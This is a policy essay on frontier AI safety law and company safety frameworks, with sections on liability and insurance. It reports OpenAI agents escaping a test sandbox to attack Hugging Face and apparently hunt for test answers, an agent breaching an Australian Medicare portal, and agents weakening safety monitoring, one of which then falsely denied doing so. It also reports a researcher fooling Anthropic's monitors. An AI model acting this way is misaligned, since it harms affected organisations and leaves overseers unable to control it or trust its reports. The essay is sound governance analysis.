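Some Boeing employees who worried about the MAX had no easy way to tell the FAA. SB 53 makes it easier for staff at AI companies to report their concerns, although it does not require them to. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the act, or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would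 have done the same without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports with their directors every quarter.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed this group. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of broken laws. Under SB 53 a practice can be dangerous without being illegal, so a software engineer outside the safety team who sees a serious danger may have little protection if the company is following its framework.

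A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or failing to comply with the framework. The fine for each violation depends on its severity and can be up to $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than SB 53 and ended up close to it. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, with amendments to follow. According to CSIS, the original text required outside evaluation, protected whistleblowers and covered some cheaper models trained on the output of larger ones. The final version dropped all three. It adopts California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and requires developers to disclose whether they used an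 outside evaluator.

New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A proposed successor to New York's law would bring back independent audits and could limit the computing resources companies use (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed in 2026 as SB 315, largely follows California's approach and sets the same deadlines for reporting incidents, but it also requires an independent audit every year. Of the three states, only Illinois requires any outside check.

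An audit's value depends on what the auditor judges. A compliance audit compares what the developer did with what it promised in its framework. An adequacy audit would also assess whether those promises are enough to protect the public. California's legislature considered compliance audits in 2025. According to CalMatters' bill history, a clause that was later dropped would have had an independent auditor report each year, starting in 2030, on whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol.

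The Illinois audits are probably closer to this kind of check, because the state, like California, leaves the framework's content mostly to the developer. An auditor who wanted to judge whether a framework was adequate would have no official risk limit to apply. A compliance audit could still catch a company that had skipped its own tests, and such an audit might have helped Columbia Gas before 2018. But it would pass a company that had promised very few tests and done them all.

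### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European AI Office can add smaller models that it considers a systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS counted about 15 models between the EU and California thresholds in May 2026.

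The act states these duties broadly and leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still comply and show it in another way. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI has signed the code.

Signatories must have third parties evaluate their models unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find suitable experts. Companies argued that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for companies that cannot find experts may become important, because few people outside the leading companies have the expertise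 and equipment to test the most advanced models.

The code also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out. Its reporting deadlines depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

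Developers still choose many of their own risk thresholds under the code. The main difference from California is that the European Commission, which alone enforces these rules, can judge whether the result satisfies the act. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Coglianese and Nash consider this kind of reserved power essential to management-based regulation.

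| Law | Who writes the standard? | Who checks compliance? | Who can stop the activity? | Who pays for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | The developer, on ten set topics | The developer; the attorney general can investigate and sue | The developer, unless a court acts under another law | The developer, if a court holds it liable |
| New York (RAISE Act) | The developer | The developer, which discloses any outside evaluation | The developer, unless a court acts under another law | The developer, if a court holds it liable |
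| Illinois (SB 315) | The developer | An outside auditor, every year | The developer, unless a court acts under another law | The developer, if a court holds it liable |
| European Union (AI Act and code) | The EU in broad terms; the developer sets many thresholds | The developer, usually with an outside evaluator; the Commission | The Commission | The developer, if a court holds it liable |

### The federal government

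The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws. In December 2025 an executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override them. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws let developers meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. In California this applies to incident reports, and the federal rule must be about as strict as the state's or stricter. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, though several bills are pending.

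Events in 2026 pushed the administration towards more oversight. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then spoke of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June was much weaker, creating a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI also have agreements for a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test their models.

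On June 12, however, the government issued a binding export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for people who were not US citizens. Anthropic withdrew both models entirely, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were citizens, and restored them on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

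The comparison with a licence is fair in one respect, because a company that expects the government to block a release has good reason to ask first. But an applicant for an engineering licence knows which degree, experience and examinations the state requires. The administration has not published an equivalent list for AI models or said what would make one safe enough. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing arrangement. California can make a developer explain its safety decisions, but it cannot block a release, as the federal government has shown it can.

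On September 29, 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

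The auditors will therefore start work before those standards exist. The companies will also hire their own auditors, as FIGG hired the firm that reviewed its bridge in Miami. If the standards specify what the auditors must examine, the accord could avoid the narrow review that failed there. But a company that misses a deadline breaks no law unless it has written its commitment into a framework that a state requires it to follow.

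### How California's law has worked so far

The first major test came in July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental models when AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped their isolated environment. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face said the agents had gained access to five customer datasets.

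This was an unsupervised cyberattack by a model outside its developer's control, and the legislature had named both dangers in SB 53. Yet the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the four definitions clearly did not apply, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The fourth, which covers deception, is more arguable. A test of hacking skill is not necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer, but the state would also have to show that the agents used deception and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

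A near miss can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt, as a few strange strain readings could have done on the *Titan*. SB 53 mostly requires reports after serious harm. Even a lower threshold would not have produced an early report in OpenAI's case, because the reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

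Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill. Newsom issued an executive order in September to strengthen oversight of AI (Teale, *Governors take major actions on AI*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

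California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

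Under the older laws, Bonta is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change how it works and for the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, neither of which SB 53 offers. The fines are smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. They would total a little over $400,000 if the court counted each of the more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents as one violation, though it could count them differently. The orders would probably matter more to the company than the fines. California does not appear to have collected any fine under SB 53.

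Two recent reports support the law's basic approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi and 12 co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. One co-author now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic.

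So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It does not give officials a right to inspect a developer or test its models, so they depend on company reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's ordinary investigative powers. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

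Ziosi and co-authors accept that California must strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat several basic choices as questions of implementation, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Requiring detailed frameworks would make it easier to tell when a developer had broken its own, but it would not give the state the power to set the level of acceptable risk.

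## How AI developers have applied and changed their own safety frameworks

California can fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and may change it. How much the law protects the public therefore depends on what companies promise and on what they do when a promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the longest record on both. It published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

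Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the policy is voluntary and that the company deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The policy is therefore not the document that California enforces, and breaching it does not automatically breach California law, although the state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply.

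### From threshold to decision

At the end of 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. It also introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, so it has some stake in their success. A typical framework has four parts:

1. A capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to pose a severe risk
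2. A way of judging whether a model has reached the threshold
3. The safeguards the company will apply if it has
4. A person or body that decides

Nine of the 12 frameworks set capability thresholds. Nine also gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

One example is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which matters because a model that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. In this second case, automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling in speed, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

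Because AI progress compounds, doubling its rate more than doubles the gain in a year. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic has no fixed test for whether a model has passed a threshold, and says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show this. Its staff gather the evidence and present their argument in a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months.

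If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of how its models behave. A separate column of the policy gives much more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, including that a developer should be able to show that even a hostile government could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

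Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Both must approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

The officer resembles an engineer in responsible charge, since a named person answers for the decision. But no licensing board can bar the officer from practice, and the officer has limited independence. Anthropic's rules exclude outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, but the current officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder.

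### Eight revisions in three years

Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes and usually gives a reason for each.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research; replaced fixed tests with a reasoned case; extended the assessment interval from three months to six | Fixed tests went out of date, and the short interval led to rushed work |
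| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | The promise added needless complexity |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand | The risks at that level did not require it |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the promise to keep risk acceptable whatever competitors did; added risk reports and public safety goals | One company cannot control the risk from the whole industry |
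| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified the research threshold and the company's freedom to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None given in the log |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To track the threat better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the research threshold; limited fully unredacted reports to a smaller group of at least 200 staff; required the company to disclose redactions | The threshold was hard to define, and some material was too sensitive to share widely |

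Some of the revisions, such as risk reports and the trust's new powers, give outsiders more to examine than the first version did. But Anthropic has also relaxed requirements several times at about the time they began to matter. It excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard the same month it first applied that standard to a model. In 2024 it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and responded in part by doubling the interval between rounds.

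Anthropic's change to its weapons threshold is more serious. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons. Since May 2026 it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists such work requires. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, the company's models may give significant help to relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. The new wording may describe the danger better, since a shortage of experts probably stops most groups, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree with that before the change took effect.

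### The promise that Anthropic gave up

The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out itself and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls a roadmap, and grades its own progress towards them, but these are not "hard commitments" either.

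Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its safety framework. First, the science of testing was too weak to show clearly when a model had passed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, no single company could put in place some of the safeguards it expected to need later. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

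Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, accepts this reasoning up to a point, because it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and it notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

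Anthropic mainly argues that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. That may be true, but any competitor could make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. Anthropic seems to recognise this problem, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

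### What happens if competitors do less

Version 3.4 makes Anthropic's strictest promises depend on the competition. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
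- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their safeguards.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

None of the listed cases covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases not listed, but it does not commit to doing so. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

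OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar escape clauses earlier. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed before making any adjustment, announce the adjustment publicly and ensure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

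These clauses appear alongside promises that sound firm. METR quotes OpenAI's commitment not to release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. The thresholds are based on descriptions of each danger, and an internal safety advisory group approves those descriptions.

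The three companies also measure the same danger differently. For help with known biological weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" assistance compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether it can "significantly help" someone with basic technical training. Google DeepMind asks whether helping people with low or medium resources would cause severe additional expected harm. A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, and a regulator would find it hard to say which threshold was right.

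### Have all three gone back on their word?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants the federal government to set binding standards, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three has "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" in the past two years. The text of that statement gives no examples. ARI's August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, adds that developers can revise their commitments "at will".

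The charge is right about Anthropic. The company's own account of version 3.0 says the earlier policy committed it to keeping risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic replies that the old commitment could not have achieved its purpose.

For OpenAI, the April 2025 revision is the clearest evidence. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would handle it through other policies, which narrowed the framework. It also added the clause about competitors, which permits weaker safeguards, but this does not show that OpenAI has used the clause. California alleges that OpenAI also broke its internal policies before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disputes the suit, and no court has ruled on it.

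The third version of Google DeepMind's framework added harmful manipulation, a subject close to the one OpenAI dropped. This does not answer ARI's charge, because a company can add a risk to its list and still be free to relax its safeguards. But ARI names no instances of Google DeepMind relaxing its safeguards, so it has not shown that this happened. "At will" is also slightly too strong for companies that California's law covers, since they must publish and justify material changes to the framework the law requires.

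### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic itself reported one of the most serious known failures to apply a framework. In its May 2025 safeguards report, it said it met its standard for dangerous models partly by running classifiers, programs that block requests for help with weapons as they arrive. In August 2026 it disclosed that these classifiers had not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers.

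About 50,000 people had access to the models and exchanged some 133 million messages with them, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that could have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic. This was a common-mode failure, like the one at the gas regulator station in the Merrimack Valley.

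Anthropic later had a model search the messages. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk. It also said that discovering the gap made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered.

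Whether this broke the policy depends on an exception. Anthropic's standard let some trusted users work without the classifiers, but the policy called for access controls and monitoring for them. Contractors who were weakly vetted and whose use was not logged do not seem to fit that description. There is no sign that any authority has penalised the company. The only formal consequence so far is that Anthropic corrected its February risk report, which had rated the risk from its models as "very low" while the gap was open. Anthropic now says the rating should have been "low".

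The episode seems to have done little damage, but it is strong evidence of the limits of self-assessment. For most of a year the company did not know that one of its main safeguards was off, and in the middle of that period it published a report on how safe its models were. An outside auditor might have found the gap by comparing the policy with what was running on each platform, but would have missed it by reading only the report, which did not consider those platforms.

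### The threshold of two

METR has examined Anthropic's risk reports more closely than anyone else outside the company. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One of the faults was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from elsewhere supported that conclusion.

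By the time of the August report, the company was close to its threshold. In the public version, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

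In Anthropic's illustration, a factor of 1.97 would turn the ninefold yearly gain into one of about 76, compared with 81 at the threshold. The measurement uncertainty is far larger than that difference. "Less than 2" was therefore accurate as a central estimate but misleading, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

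A second METR study looked at Anthropic's progress in October. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR's researchers scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff, though METR did not ask to use the models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. In their main analysis, benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase.

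Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. The risk that publishing methods for faster AI research could make the danger worse is a serious reason for redaction, but it does not explain why a government body could not see the evidence in confidence.

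Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

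Others had already reached a similar conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read the study's public version and Anthropic's policy and judged that the company had crossed the threshold (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, November 6, 2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for counting expected progress, because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But its forecasts are redacted, so outsiders cannot judge whether it made the decision early, late or on time.

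The practical effect is also unclear. The policy requires a full outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the redactions prevent the public from assessing it. Yet on November 9 Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. The company could argue that it has crossed the threshold but has no model that triggers the review. It says it is still evaluating the implications.

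### Late discoveries and late notices

A safety framework works only if the company notices when something goes wrong. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, summarised the company's account of incidents in which its models acted against real systems during tests. The earliest took place in April 2026, and Anthropic did not detect it for about three months. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar objected that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

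One company's admission led another to search its records, which is also an argument for disclosure. Anthropic has since widened its monitoring of agents inside the company. It has also asked the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of safety practices, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI has disclosed many cases of its agents misbehaving, often late. By October 16, 2026, it had described 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the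 direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". On October 20 OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so.

Publishing a list of its problems suggests the company was not trying to hide them, but a list published months later helps researchers more than it helps the people affected. The operators of the Australian portal needed to know about the agent's access in June, when they could have checked what it had reached and closed the way in.

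### What the companies did without an order

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, two months before the government intervened. It also does not plan to ship another model, Model 2, though its reasons could be commercial. The withdrawal of Mythos in June is weaker evidence of restraint because the government ordered it, as is the limited release of GPT-5.6, which the government requested.

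The old policy also changed what Anthropic did. The company says it developed better classifiers to meet its own standard and applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

Companies have also let outsiders assess the risks from their AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered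 the researcher's notes, so it would be very hard for a current model to do the same.

Anthropic allowed METR to publish that result and the criticism of its risk reports. It had the right to veto a METR review of another part of the August report, on the risk that its models might secretly work against the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who depends on the company for access still has no guarantee that it will be as tolerant next time. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report under the power it gained in April, but had not done so when the report came out.

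## Whether the argument for exemption holds for frontier AI

The argument for exemption holds only if developers in general have an incentive to be safe, understand the risk, review their own work adequately and remain under effective government supervision. Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026 without being ordered to, which shows that an AI developer can sometimes put caution ahead of sales, but occasional restraint is not enough to establish that developers generally meet these conditions.

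### Whether a developer could pay for a catastrophe

The incentive premise is most convincing for harm that a developer can afford to pay for. Under SB 53, property damage above $1 billion counts as catastrophic. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, so $1 billion is about a week's revenue. A company that expected to pay such a bill would have good reason to spend heavily on avoiding it.

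It is harder to judge whether developers could pay larger bills. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them could pay $20 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many of the start-ups probably could not, although Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to raise the money from investors. These companies' finances have changed a great deal since. Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year in mid-2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, along with a net loss of $80.7 billion.

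Trout concluded that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. But the $20 billion figure is roughly the most that one company can insure, not an estimate of the possible harm. A pandemic started with a model's help could cost far more. Suppose a company worth $300 billion, OpenAI's valuation in March 2025, could cause $1 trillion of harm. Its owners can lose only the $300 billion, so on Shavell's analysis they would count at most 30 per cent of the harm when deciding how much to spend on prevention. If they had only a one-in-four chance of having to pay, they would count 7.5 per cent.

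Victims may struggle to make a developer pay. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware, in which case the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Courts also have little experience with claims over harm from AI. In November 2025, seven families sued developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts these cases among the earliest tests of liability for such harm.

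Existing law may still be stricter than developers expect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework, could also help a court decide what reasonable care requires.

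Developers do pay when victims can trace the harm to them. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Copyright owners can usually show which works a company used, but people harmed by a cyberattack or a pathogen would have much more trouble linking the harm to one model.

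### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make up for a developer's limited assets, but developers have little compared with the possible losses. In October 2025 Insurance Journal relayed a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is 1.5 per cent of Trout's $20 billion. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared that cover with the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors, some of which the company was considering using to settle lawsuits.

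When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Trout's figures support this. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to protect them against every other kind of loss. Their policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would rule out cover for several of the disasters people fear from AI.

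Some insurers also want to exclude AI by name. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, but AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, as the newsletter article *The coverage gap* notes. Verisk, which supplies the industry's standard forms, has written three exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use them. A lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but thought that some would cover the risk for a higher premium.

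Many older insurance policies do not mention AI, so what they cover is open to dispute. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a mixture of explicit cover, uncertain cover and exclusion.

An AI exclusion in an insurance policy matters mainly because it leaves no insurer with a reason to inspect the developer. It does not necessarily make the developer less careful, since an uninsured company still risks its own assets.

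Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would inspect developers well. In cyber insurance, companies usually fill in long questionnaires that miss important technical details, and insurers set most premiums by revenue or industry. A company that improves its security may therefore not get a lower premium. Insurers also failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many premiums afterwards. They would have even less data on AI disasters, and there is little agreement on which safeguards work.

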